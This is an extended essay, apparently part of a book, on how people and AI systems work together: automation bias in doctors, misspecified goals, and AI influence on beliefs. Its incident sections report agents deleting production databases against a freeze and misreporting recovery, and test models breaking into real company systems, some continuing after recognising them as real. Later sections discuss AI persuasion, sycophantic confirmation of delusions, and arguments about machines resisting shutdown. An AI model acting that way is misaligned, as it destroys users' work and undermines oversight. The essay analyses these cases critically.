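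It is hard to know when to check a chatbot's answer, because a wrong answer usually reads just like a right one. A taxi driver will notice if her navigation app sends her to a closed road, but probably not if it sends her on a route ten minutes longer than necessary. The longer she has relied on the app, the less she knows about other routes.

People may trust an AI even when they have clear evidence that it is wrong. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) ran two experiments in which physicians saw an AI's erroneous classifications along with information about how well a treatment worked. The treatment worked equally well for both groups in the first experiment and for neither in the second. The physicians could have used this information to override the AI, but they trusted its classifications in both experiments. In the second, they also did not realize that the treatment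 was ineffective.

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarizes a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who explained such behaviour by how people allocate their attention. Checking takes attention away from the rest of a person's work, and she has no reason to check a tool that seems to be working well. People can therefore check selectively, but someone who waits until an answer feels wrong will probably check too little.

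### What doctors do with wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice or to miss what it fails to flag. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. A doctor commits an error of commission if she prescribes a drug because an AI wrongly recommended it. She commits an error of omission if she overlooks a dangerous drug combination because the AI gave no warning.

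Experiments with wrong advice mostly measure errors of commission, but errors of omission may be just as serious with chatbots. If a summary of a patient's file leaves out an allergy, every sentence in it can be true, and a doctor who checks each one will find nothing wrong.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Trust or Verify?*, planned a randomized trial to measure how far doctors follow a chatbot's mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The participants were 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as the usual medical resources. For half the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations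 for three of the six cases. The other half received all the recommendations unaltered.

Three reviewers, who did not know which group a doctor belonged to, scored the reasoning. Doctors with unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and those with the flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The flawed advice also lowered the share of correct first-choice diagnoses from 90.5% to 76.1%. These averages cover all six cases, including three in which both groups had good advice. If the errors did no harm in those three, the losses in the other three were about twice as large, or roughly 28 points for the reasoning score.

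Twenty hours of training did not make the doctors safe from the AI's flawed advice, even though they did not have to look at it. The trial had no untrained group, so it does not show whether training helped. It also had no group without AI, so we can't tell whether doctors with the flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, used mistakes an AI made on its own rather than planted ones. They built an assistant called CORA, which searches medical texts and cites sources for its answers. Forty-six physicians in dermatology from 21 countries each answered 16 questions alone. They then saw CORA's answer, judged whether each cited source supported it, and could change their own answer.

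CORA raised the physicians' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of 736 answers, 110 changed from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. But the physicians' resistance to bad advice depended heavily on the citations. When physicians were right and CORA was wrong, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases where they thought no source supported CORA, but in only 8 of 23 where they thought at least one did.

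These physicians checked the sources, reading and judging them one by one. Their judgments were generally a useful guide. CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most of the physicians who rated the citations saw support for its answer, and on 65.8% of the others. But CORA chose the sources as well as the answer, so a physician who checks a wrong answer only against passages CORA selected may become more confident in it.

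The numbers behind this contrast are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive citations at random. The questions where a wrong answer seemed well supported may have been harder. Some physicians may also have judged a source supportive because CORA's answer had already persuaded them.

Expertise seems to protect people somewhat more than training does. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists rated a mammogram correctly.

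| Experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Medical Economics reports that algorithm aversion is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians, so part of these radiologists' advantage may come from some of them following AI less often, whether it is right or wrong, rather than from spotting errors.

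Doctors make some of the same mistakes as an AI without seeing its suggestions, so not all agreement with a wrong AI is automation bias. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to every consultation, but the doctors saw its suggestions in only some of them. When the assistant was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched the assistant's 55.8% of the time if they could see its suggestions and 38.8% of the time if they could not.

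The 17-point difference is a better estimate of the AI's influence than the 55.8% figure, though the difference was not statistically significant. One of the researchers is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

These experiments also contain far more wrong advice than a good system would give. Half of the recommendations were wrong in the flawed-advice group of the Pakistani trial, and 30% were wrong in the main part of the mammogram experiment. The harm in ordinary use depends on both how often the AI errs and how often people follow its errors. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) put the rate of automation bias in its purest form among pathologists at about 7%. Time pressure did not make it more frequent, but seemed to make the resulting errors more severe.

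The experiments are better evidence of how people respond to wrong answers than of how many patients are harmed. They give the strongest reason not to trust a system when nobody has measured its error rate.

### Getting people to check again

An obvious remedy is to have the AI explain itself so that users can spot its mistakes. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, with 101 American radiologists who each diagnosed 20 cases from scans and short descriptions. One group worked without AI. The other three received GPT-4's output, including its mistakes, as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses, or step-by-step reasoning.

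Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI. The diagnosis alone and the list produced smaller gains that were not statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the model's reasoning helps doctors identify and correct its errors.

Their figures for wrong advice support this conclusion less than one would expect. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists agreed with GPT-4 in 30.4% of cases if they saw its step-by-step reasoning and in 30.6% if they saw only the diagnosis. So the reasoning does not seem to have helped them resist errors, and most of its benefit probably came from cases where GPT-4 was right.

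The list of five misled radiologists, who agreed with its wrong first choice in 63.3% to 80.0% of cases. Perhaps a list makes readers think somebody has already considered the alternatives. But GPT-4 made only four to seven mistakes in each format, so a few unusual cases could have changed these figures a lot. The reasoning and the lists were also about three times as long as the diagnoses alone, so a busy radiologist would have more to read.

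Other experiments suggest the same. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, showing physicians a model's reasoning did not undo the effect of its biased answers, though the estimates were very imprecise.

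An explanation may help more if the user can check it against something outside the model. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) compared an AI whose reasoning showed verifiable use of tools with one that only reasoned. Physicians trusted some wrong outputs and distrusted some right ones from both, but did so less often with the AI that used tools.

A different approach is to have the person answer before seeing the AI's answer. She can then compare her own judgment with the AI's, which should make her less dependent on its framing. *AI Consilium* reports a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues that compared AI as a first opinion with AI as a second opinion. Both led to better diagnoses than conventional resources did, but working with the AI was not clearly better than letting the AI diagnose alone.

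The physicians who used CORA also answered first, and they still gave up right answers when the citations looked good. Answering first can also make people attached to their answers. When CORA was right and a physician was wrong, the physician did not switch to the right answer in 36% of cases. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* were also reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first assessments, whether or not the suggestions were correct. Neither study had a comparison group that saw the AI's answer first, so it is unclear how much of this reluctance comes from answering first.

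Warning people about particular answers has produced the most promising result. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests, along with an accuracy rating and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation. The rating was the average from three language models of different families. The group that saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group that didn't (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

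The lights partly resolve the dilemma. A doctor can accept recommendations by default and look closely only at those that get a red light, so she no longer has to rely on her own sense that something is wrong. This requires running three more models on every case. A mistaken red light also wastes her time or may lead her to overrule a right answer.

The benefit might be smaller outside the experiment. The researchers had inserted the errors themselves, so there was no particular reason for the three models to make the same ones. Because language models often learn from similar texts, all four might make the same mistake on a real case. The doctor would then see a green light beside a wrong diagnosis and would be less likely to check it, because she had learned to trust the light.

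## When the machine misunderstands what is wanted

A doctor and a diagnostic program share the aim of naming the patient's disease. Many other tasks begin with a person telling a machine what she wants. The machine may follow her instructions without error and still produce something she didn't want.

### The monkey's paw and King Midas

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, gave the classic warning about giving a machine the wrong purpose. When two agencies "essentially foreign to each other" work together for a common purpose but communicate that purpose incompletely, people should expect unsatisfactory results. If nobody can step in once the machine has started, perhaps because it works too fast, its owner had better be sure that she has given it the purpose she really wants, "and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

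Wiener's examples suggest what he means by "foreign", which he doesn't define. In one, a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity bankrupts its owner, who learns six months too late that he should have stopped making bottles nobody would buy. A human manager would know without being told that the point of making bottles is to sell them. In another, a machine learns from war games when to launch weapons. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points in a war the country doesn't survive.

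He compares such machines to the magic in old tales, which he calls literal-minded. In W. W. Jacobs's story of the monkey's paw, a man acquires a talisman that grants three wishes and asks for £200. An official from his son's factory soon tells him that the machinery has killed his son and that the company is sending £200 as consolation. The father wishes for his son back, but a ghost knocks at the door, and he uses the last wish to send it away. He had asked for the money without specifying what he was unwilling to lose for it.

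Another of Wiener's tales, from the *Arabian Nights*, fits the argument badly. A fisherman frees a genie from its prison and finds that it has vowed to destroy him. The genie hasn't misunderstood anything, so a clearer instruction wouldn't have helped.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses King Midas in a similar way in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Midas wishes for everything he touches to turn to gold. He discovers his mistake at his next meal, when his food turns to gold too, while the bottle manufacturer needs months to discover its mistake. In Oliveira's retelling, a genie grants the wish, Midas can't reverse it, and he dies rich and alone. In Ovid's version, a god grants the wish and later lets Midas wash it off in a river. Both differences matter because a bad instruction does much less harm if the person notices quickly and can take it back.

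A machine can miss what a person wants in at least four ways. Suppose a woman asks an AI agent to book the cheapest flight to a conference in Paris:

- The instruction was incomplete. She forgot to mention that she can't travel on Friday, and the agent books a Friday flight.
- A measure stood in for the goal. She wants a cheap trip, but the agent compares ticket prices, so it picks an airport so far out that the taxi costs more than she saved.
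- The agent accepted a false premise. She gave the wrong date for the conference, and the agent booked for that date.
- The agent misjudged where its task ended. It booked a good flight and then cancelled a train ticket she already had.

An instruction can be incomplete, rest on a false premise, or both, and the two problems need different remedies. The person giving the instruction can complete it by saying more, but that won't correct a false premise, because she believes it herself.

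### Oliveira's examples and their sources

Oliveira illustrates the problem with a simulated two-legged robot from Ha's (2018) *Reinforcement Learning for Improving Agent Design*. In his account, a program had to get the robot from point A to point B and could alter the robot's body as long as it kept two legs and a head. The program made the robot so tall that it could reach B by falling over.

In Ha's main experiments, the robot had to cross random terrain within a time limit without falling over. The program could change the length and width of each leg part by up to 75%, while the head stayed the same. It tried 192 candidates at a time, each combining a body with a way of moving it. It scored every candidate over 16 attempts, then shifted the next candidates towards those that had scored well.

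On the hardest course, which had hills and pits, the program gave the robot longer and mostly thinner legs. The redesigned robot walked and scored 335, against 313 for the original body, and it mastered the course in 12 hours of computing instead of 40. When Ha repeated the experiment ten times, the redesign raised the average score from 300 to 326.

The falling robot comes from a side experiment in which Ha removed the limits on body size. Oliveira mentions that it appeared because the experiment lacked constraints, yet in his caption he describes the design as respecting the rules. The 75% limit had kept such designs out, and Ha warns that removing it may produce unrealistic bodies.

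Ha wanted a robot that walks, but the score that stood in for this goal rewarded progress along the course, and a tall enough body makes a lot of progress by toppling over. The program did not interpret anyone's wishes, although Oliveira concludes that an AI like this serves its own interpretation of them. The walker's controller was a small network with 24 inputs and four outputs, and the procedure that adjusted the network and the body used only the score. When Ha changed the score to reward smaller legs, the program produced a robot that could cross the easy course on legs with 8% of their original area.

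Oliveira takes the next example from Brian Christian's 2020 book *The Alignment Problem*. A model meant to predict which offenders would commit further crimes instead predicted which of them the authorities would arrest and convict again. Christian calls this "a potentially crucial distinction".

Suppose, for example, that 40% of former offenders in each of two districts commit another crime. Police catch half of them in the heavily policed district and a quarter in the other, so the rearrest rates are 20% and 10%. A model that predicts rearrest perfectly will rate people from the heavily policed district as twice as risky, though they reoffend at the same rate. Christian warns that such a system "begins to sculpt the very reality it is meant to predict". If the authorities respond to the ratings by watching those people more closely, they will catch more of them, and the new data will seem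 to confirm the model.

Oliveira presents this as a problem of communicating with a machine that thinks in a way alien to ours. Here too, the machine seems to have done what its makers trained it to do. People chose to measure rearrest, presumably because courts have records of arrests and convictions but not of undetected crimes. A human statistician using the same records would have had the same problem.

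Oliveira's third example is a user who asks ChatGPT to name the five people who landed on the moon. He quotes an unsourced remark that the chatbot "wants to give you five names" and adds that the real number is four. In fact, twelve people have walked on the moon, so the question implies too few people, not too many as Oliveira claims. A chatbot could name five of them correctly, but it would be a mistake to let the user think there were no others.

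He uses the example to explain AI hallucination, which he describes as mistaken reliance on the details in a prompt. The term usually covers more, including falsehoods that nothing in the prompt suggested, but the failure he describes does occur. A researcher writing in The Conway Daily Sun asked ChatGPT about a scene in the film *Good Will Hunting* that refers to Hitler. There is no such scene, but ChatGPT described one vividly. The researcher's group then asked five leading models about nonexistent scenes in films and novels, and found that a model may maintain its false account even when the user challenges it with facts.

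A friend who knew the film would probably have asked "What scene?" Someone who thinks closely with a chatbot risks getting her own mistake back with convincing details that make it look like confirmation.

### The coding agent that deleted a database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app by chatting with an AI agent made by the software company Replit. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes, and the agent had instructions not to proceed without human approval.

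The monkey's paw is a poor comparison because the instruction was clear. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it said it had "panicked" after its queries came back empty. According to Gizmodo, the agent had detected what looked like an empty database. If so, it acted on a false premise, and it also misjudged the limits of its task, because it should not have changed anything during a freeze.

The agent's explanation is weak evidence, however. A language model asked why it did something will generate a plausible answer, whether or not that answer describes what caused the action. "Panicked" is what a person might say in that position. The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't recover the data by rolling the app back to an earlier state. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback that also reverses database changes. SaaStr explains that the agent had no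 access to Replit's internal documentation on backups and rollback.

Lemkin seems to have misunderstood the agent as well. He relied on the freeze to prevent changes, but it was apparently only an instruction that the agent could fail to follow. SaaStr says that users had no planning-only mode, so the agent could do damage even while they were discussing strategy with it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. Fortune reports that the company began to separate development databases from live ones automatically, improved its rollback system and started work on a planning-only mode. These changes limit what the agent can destroy when it misunderstands instructions, without requiring it to understand them any better.

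Lemkin told Fortune that if he had known more about AI at the time, "the same things would have happened", but he would have challenged the agent's claim about the lost data. Doing so would have spared him some distress.

The company founder lifeof_jer gives a similar account from 2026 in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The founder says a coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's live database and its backups in nine seconds. When asked to explain itself, the agent listed the safety rules it had violated. This is only the founder's account, but if it is accurate, an agent can correctly state a rule it has just broken, so a model's ability to repeat an instruction is little assurance that it will follow it.

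### The tests that reached real companies

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a false premise in the instructions given to AI models. The exercises required Anthropic's models to break into fictional computer systems and find a hidden piece of information. According to the instructions, the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but it did have access because Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that helped run the tests, had misunderstood each other. In six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed, the models had broken into the real systems of three organisations.

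Each incident involved a different model, and the models differed in what they took their situation to be.

| Model | How it understood its situation | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took a real company for the intended target, then recognised in all four runs that the system was real | Continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Suspected that it was on the real internet, then concluded that it was in a simulation | Continued, and software it had released ran on 15 real systems |
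| Internal research model | Assumed that everything it reached was simulated, then concluded that its target was real | Stopped |

Early in the run, Mythos 5 suspected that it might be on the real internet, and noted in its reasoning that its plan would then be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It dismissed the suspicion, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, which it took as proof that the environment was staged. The date was correct, but the model had presumably learned mostly from text written in earlier years. It never returned to the question, and when outside computers began to install its software, it took them for scripted parts of the test.

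The instructions also set no limits on where the models could look. Anthropic thinks the models probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet if the instructions had made clear which systems were part of the exercise.

Anthropic says it found no evidence that any of the models was pursuing a goal of its own, and it regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure to align the models with human intentions. It has an interest in that conclusion, although it was also arranging for METR to review the transcripts independently. Anthropic says that when a model recognised a real system and carried on, it did so because it assumed the system was part of the challenge. This explanation fits Opus 4.7 less well than the other models, because the detailed account reports that reasoning in only two of the four Opus 4.7 runs and gives no reason for the other two.

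### Whether a contest for control is inevitable

A misunderstanding and a conflict of goals can do the same damage. To tell them apart, it helps to ask whether the machine would have acted differently if it had correct information about its situation and what people wanted. If so, it had misunderstood. Otherwise, clearer communication won't solve the problem.

Anthropic's research model had misunderstood, since it stopped when it realised that its target was real. The genie in the *Arabian Nights* had a conflicting goal. Opus 4.7 is harder to classify, because it carried on after learning that the system was real, but its only known goal was the one its testers had given it. It resembles an employee who knowingly breaks the law to meet his boss's sales target. He has no secret goal of his own, but explaining the target again won't help, because he already understands it and gives it too much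 weight.

Oliveira makes the much stronger claim that once two intelligent agencies, such as a person and an AI, form a cognitive system, conflicting goals are inevitable and a dispute over control follows. He calls it "too naïve" to think otherwise.

He relies partly on Wiener's comparison with slavery, in which complete intelligence and complete obedience are incompatible. Wiener imagines a clever Greek philosopher who must often have dominated the less intelligent Roman who owned him. But the philosopher had his own interests before he was enslaved, and his intelligence helped him pursue them but did not create them. The comparison shows that a conflict with a clever machine would be dangerous, but not that such a conflict has to happen.

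Oliveira also quotes Wiener's remark that disastrous results are to be expected when two agencies foreign to each other are coupled. He leaves out the next sentence, in which Wiener traces the bad results to incomplete communication. The agencies in that passage share a purpose, so Wiener is warning about misunderstanding, and the passage gives little support to a claim about rival goals.

Another of his premises comes from Clark and Chalmers, who hold that the outer parts of a coupled system matter as much causally as the inner ones. This premise doesn't lead to a dispute either. Otto's notebook affects where he goes as much as Inga's memory affects where she goes, but the notebook doesn't compete with Otto for anything.

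Oliveira adds that a machine's ultimate goal is to avoid being switched off. He offers no evidence for this, and it is false of his own example, the walking robot, because neither its inputs nor its score involved an off switch. A more careful claim is that almost any goal gives a capable machine a reason to stay on, because it can't finish a task once it is off. This is a serious worry about agents that pursue their tasks single-mindedly, but it depends on the goal. A machine that is unsure what people want may have reason to let them stop it, which is the idea behind a mathematical model called the off-switch game.

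Oliveira's claim is therefore strongest for the most loosely coupled systems. An AI extender, as Hernández-Orallo and Vold define it, has no autonomy, so it isn't a second agency that could fight for control. An AI agent working alone might be one, but its user is hardly coupled to it. In closely coupled systems, conflict is more likely to come from the company that supplies the AI, which may want its users to spend more time or money than they would choose to, as with some recommender systems.

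### Guessing what people mean, and asking them

"Literal-minded" no longer describes the most capable models well. Mythos 5's reasoning addressed what the testers intended. A model that can do this should make fewer mistakes when instructions are incomplete. If a woman asks for the cheapest flight, it may well work out that she doesn't want to land at three in the morning.

But a machine that infers intent correctly can still act on a false premise. Mythos 5 correctly inferred that the testers wouldn't want a real attack, and it went ahead because it was wrong about where it was. A machine's guesses are also harder to notice than gaps in its instructions. Someone who uses a literal machine soon learns to say more, because it regularly makes mistakes when she leaves something out. A machine that usually guesses right gives her less practice in spelling things out and may give no sign when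 it has guessed wrong.

It could ask her instead. Suppose that p is the probability that the machine's guess is wrong, H is the harm a wrong guess would do, and q is the cost of interrupting her. If her answer would settle the matter, asking is worthwhile when

p × H > q

Suppose there is a 5% chance that the agent has picked the wrong airport, and correcting the booking would take her three hours. The expected loss is nine minutes, so a question that takes her one minute is worth asking. For irreversible actions, the machine should ask even when it is almost certain. If deleting a database would destroy 300 hours of work, a one-minute question is worthwhile unless the chance of a mistake is below 1 in 18,000.

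The rule works only if the machine estimates p sensibly, and Mythos 5 had reasoned its way to near certainty. The machine also has to follow the rule. Replit's agent had explicit instructions to get approval but went ahead without asking. Finally, the person has to read the question. Someone who has approved thirty harmless requests in a morning may well approve the next one without reading it, for much the same reason that people stop checking an adviser who is usually right.

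There is some sign of progress. Only the most recent of Anthropic's three models recognised a real target and stopped without being prompted. Anthropic says this is consistent with more advanced models responding more appropriately, but cautions that the incidents were not a controlled comparison, because the models faced different exercises and two of the three incidents consisted of a single run. Even the newest model went further than Anthropic would have liked before it stopped.

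How the person and the machine work together may matter as much as how well the machine guesses what the person wants. Midas had only one wish, whereas a writer revising a paragraph with a chatbot sees the result of each request before she makes the next, so she can correct an incomplete instruction before it does much harm. Working this closely protects her against some misunderstandings that she would miss if she delegated the task, but only where she sees each step before it takes effect. Tom's Hardware reports that Lemkin found his database gone on the ninth day of working with the agent; their conversations had not prevented an unapproved action.

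A planning-only mode gives the user of an agent some of the writer's protection, because she can read what it proposes before it can change anything. The mode protects her less when she and the agent share a false premise. Anthropic's staff also believed that their test had no internet access, so they might have read the models' plans and approved them.

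## How the AI changes what its user believes and wants

People sometimes talk to chatbots while they are still deciding what they want. The chatbot may then help shape what they want before carrying it out, so it can follow every instruction correctly while changing what its user asks for. This differs from the cases of Midas, who already wanted gold when he was granted a wish, and Jason Lemkin, who already wanted his database left alone when the agent deleted it. For both men, the problem arose in turning what they wanted into a result.

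An AI's influence on what its user believes or wants is harder to detect than a wrong answer. When a doctor shows automation bias, someone can compare the advice she followed with the patient's actual disease. A changed opinion or taste often can't be checked this way, and the person who holds it may well feel that she always did.

### Four ways to change a mind

Suppose a council plans to close a street to cars. A resident who mildly opposes the plan asks a chatbot to help her write to the council, and she ends up supporting the closure. This could have happened in several ways:

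- Informing: the chatbot gives her accurate figures on traffic and accidents, including those that count against the plan, and she changes her mind because of what they show.
- Persuading: it argues for the closure, choosing the best points on one side. She can see that it is arguing, and she can answer back.
- Manipulating: it gets around her judgment. A developer who will profit from the closure has paid for the chatbot's support, for example, and it hides this while playing on her fears for her son.
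- Unintended drift: nobody set out to change her view. She asks the chatbot to improve her wording, and each new version is a little friendlier to the plan than the last. By the end she has a letter in favour, and she finds that she agrees with it.

A true sentence about accidents could belong to any of these, depending on who chose it, why, and what they left out.

There is evidence for the first step of drift. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave texts that people had written on contested topics to nine language models from five families. They asked the models only to draft a social media post from an argument or to improve an existing post. The models' versions shifted systematically towards "in favor". LinkedIn already offers a rewriting feature of this kind. However, the experiment measured the posts, and a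 post can change without its author's opinion changing.

### Recommendations that shift ratings and prices

Researchers studied this problem well before chatbots became common. In *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013) ran three laboratory experiments on recommender systems, which predict what a customer will like. In two of them, people rated television programmes immediately after watching them. Before giving their ratings, they saw one that supposedly came from such a system but that the researchers had chosen or altered.

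People who saw higher predictions gave higher ratings, and the ratings shifted roughly in proportion to how much the predictions had been altered. Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency for people's judgments to stay close to a number they have already seen.

*Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers' Willingness to Pay*, a 2018 follow-up by the same researchers, found that altered recommendations also changed how much people would pay for songs. *The Hidden Side Effects of Recommendation Systems*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, draws on research into music and concludes that recommendations shape preferences as well as reflect them.

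These experiments are weak evidence about lasting taste. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) explains that a rating depends not only on how much someone likes a programme but also on the wording of the question, her mood, the reference points she has seen, and the time since she watched it. Someone who saw a prediction of four and a half stars may have enjoyed the programme more, or she may only have used the scale differently. Changes in what people pay are harder to explain this way, but a person can pay more for a song because she trusts the prediction, without liking the song any better. An experiment that measures people in one session can't show what they will choose to listen to next year.

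Even a temporary shift can mislead the people who run the system. Suppose a viewer would have given a programme three stars, but the system predicts four and the prediction moves her rating 30% of the way towards four, to 3.3. The prediction was wrong by a full star, but the developers see an error of only 0.7. They will overestimate the system's accuracy, and if they train it on her rating, it will learn partly from its own influence. Adomavicius's group later called this "preference pollution" in the title of a 2022 paper listed in *Economic Recommender Systems* (2023).

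### Assistants that finish the sentence

A writing assistant is more closely coupled to its user than a star rating is, because it suggests words while she is still deciding what to say. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant set up to argue for one side. According to Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, people with a biased assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it as people who wrote without AI. They were also more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

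*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Naaman and colleagues, 2026) found the same effect in two experiments with 2,582 people in total. Participants' attitudes on issues including the death penalty, standardized testing and felons' voting rights moved towards the position that the AI's suggestions favoured. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports that the shift was about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, and that most users noticed neither the bias nor the change in their own views.

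Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift. The researchers attribute the shift to people writing the biased view themselves, which tends to make them hold it. That can't be the whole explanation if Particle.news is right that people's views moved even when they did not accept the suggested text. Perhaps reading a suggestion while composing a sentence is enough to change a person's view.

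The researchers in both studies deliberately biased the assistant, so neither study shows how much an ordinary assistant changes its users' opinions. But in the rewriting experiment, models shifted text towards "in favor" without being told to take a side. If ordinary rewriting slants the text and slanted text shifts opinions, the resident could come to support the closure without anyone having planned it, though nobody has yet shown both steps in the same people.

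### How well AI persuades when someone asks it to

Open persuasion is easier to measure. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, and participants were not told which kind of partner they had. The table shows how much each kind of persuader changed their ratings, compared with a chat about something unrelated to politics.

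| Persuader | Shift in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| AI | about 13 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Many later practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place, but this did not improve their results significantly.

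The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, whereas the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims in its conversations fell from about 37 to 12.

Across the different groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also almost completely unable to tell when a partner was giving them false information. The share of inaccurate claims correlated at only 0.05 with their sense that the partner had lied or made things up. So the resident may believe the chatbot is informing her when it is persuading her with errors, and she will feel she has learned just as much.

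In the last experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for talking to professional fundraisers.

Most of these effects faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned the same people again. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect or any effect on donations. The remaining shift of about two points is small, but it is remarkable that a single conversation still had any effect after so long.

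The people in these experiments talked about a topic the researchers had set with an unfamiliar AI that had been instructed to persuade them. Someone who consults a chatbot every day has had hundreds of conversations with it, mostly about other things. Researchers don't yet know whether small effects add up over that many conversations, which matters more for close coupling than the size of any single effect.

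### Harmful influence in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), some of them researchers at Anthropic, looked for harmful influence in ordinary use. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with the company's Claude models from one week in December 2025. They count a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not true to her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. Asking for advice does not count by itself, since a patient can defer to her doctor and still act on her own values.

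A transcript rarely reveals what someone's values are, so the researchers mainly rated each conversation's potential to cause such harm. Severe potential was rare. Its most common form, potential to distort reality (for example, when the AI confirms a delusion or supplies invented facts), appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in those about software (under 1%).

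Some conversations also showed signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In 0.018%, users had acted against their own values, often by sending a partner or relative a message the AI had written. Some regretted it at once and wrote things like "it wasn't me".

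These percentages are small, but at 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would be 76,000 conversations. The figures for actual harm are probably too low, because people who regret a message may never return to tell the chatbot. The figures for severe cases are also approximate. Another Claude model rated the conversations, and over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. But the scale had only four levels, so a severe case rated moderate would count as agreement.

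The user usually introduced the false belief, and the AI seldom invented one and talked her into it. She proposed something, such as a plot against her, and asked the AI to confirm it. The AI agreed emphatically, and she built on its agreement. Of the four routes to the resident's change of mind, this is closest to drift, but it doesn't quite match because the user sets the direction and the AI makes her more confident in it.

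In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received a thumbs-up more often than average, as did those in which people had adopted false beliefs. Conversations in which people had acted against their values were rated well below average, presumably because those users knew that something had gone wrong. A company that relies on ratings will therefore learn about conversations that users regret, but it may mistake those that left users with false beliefs for good service.

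Sharma and colleagues also tested a model that Anthropic uses in chatbot training to predict which answers people prefer. On prompts designed to invite harmful answers, choosing the answers this model scored highest did not make harm much more or less common. This is better than one would expect from raw user ratings, but it offers little protection.

### A user who handed over his own judgment

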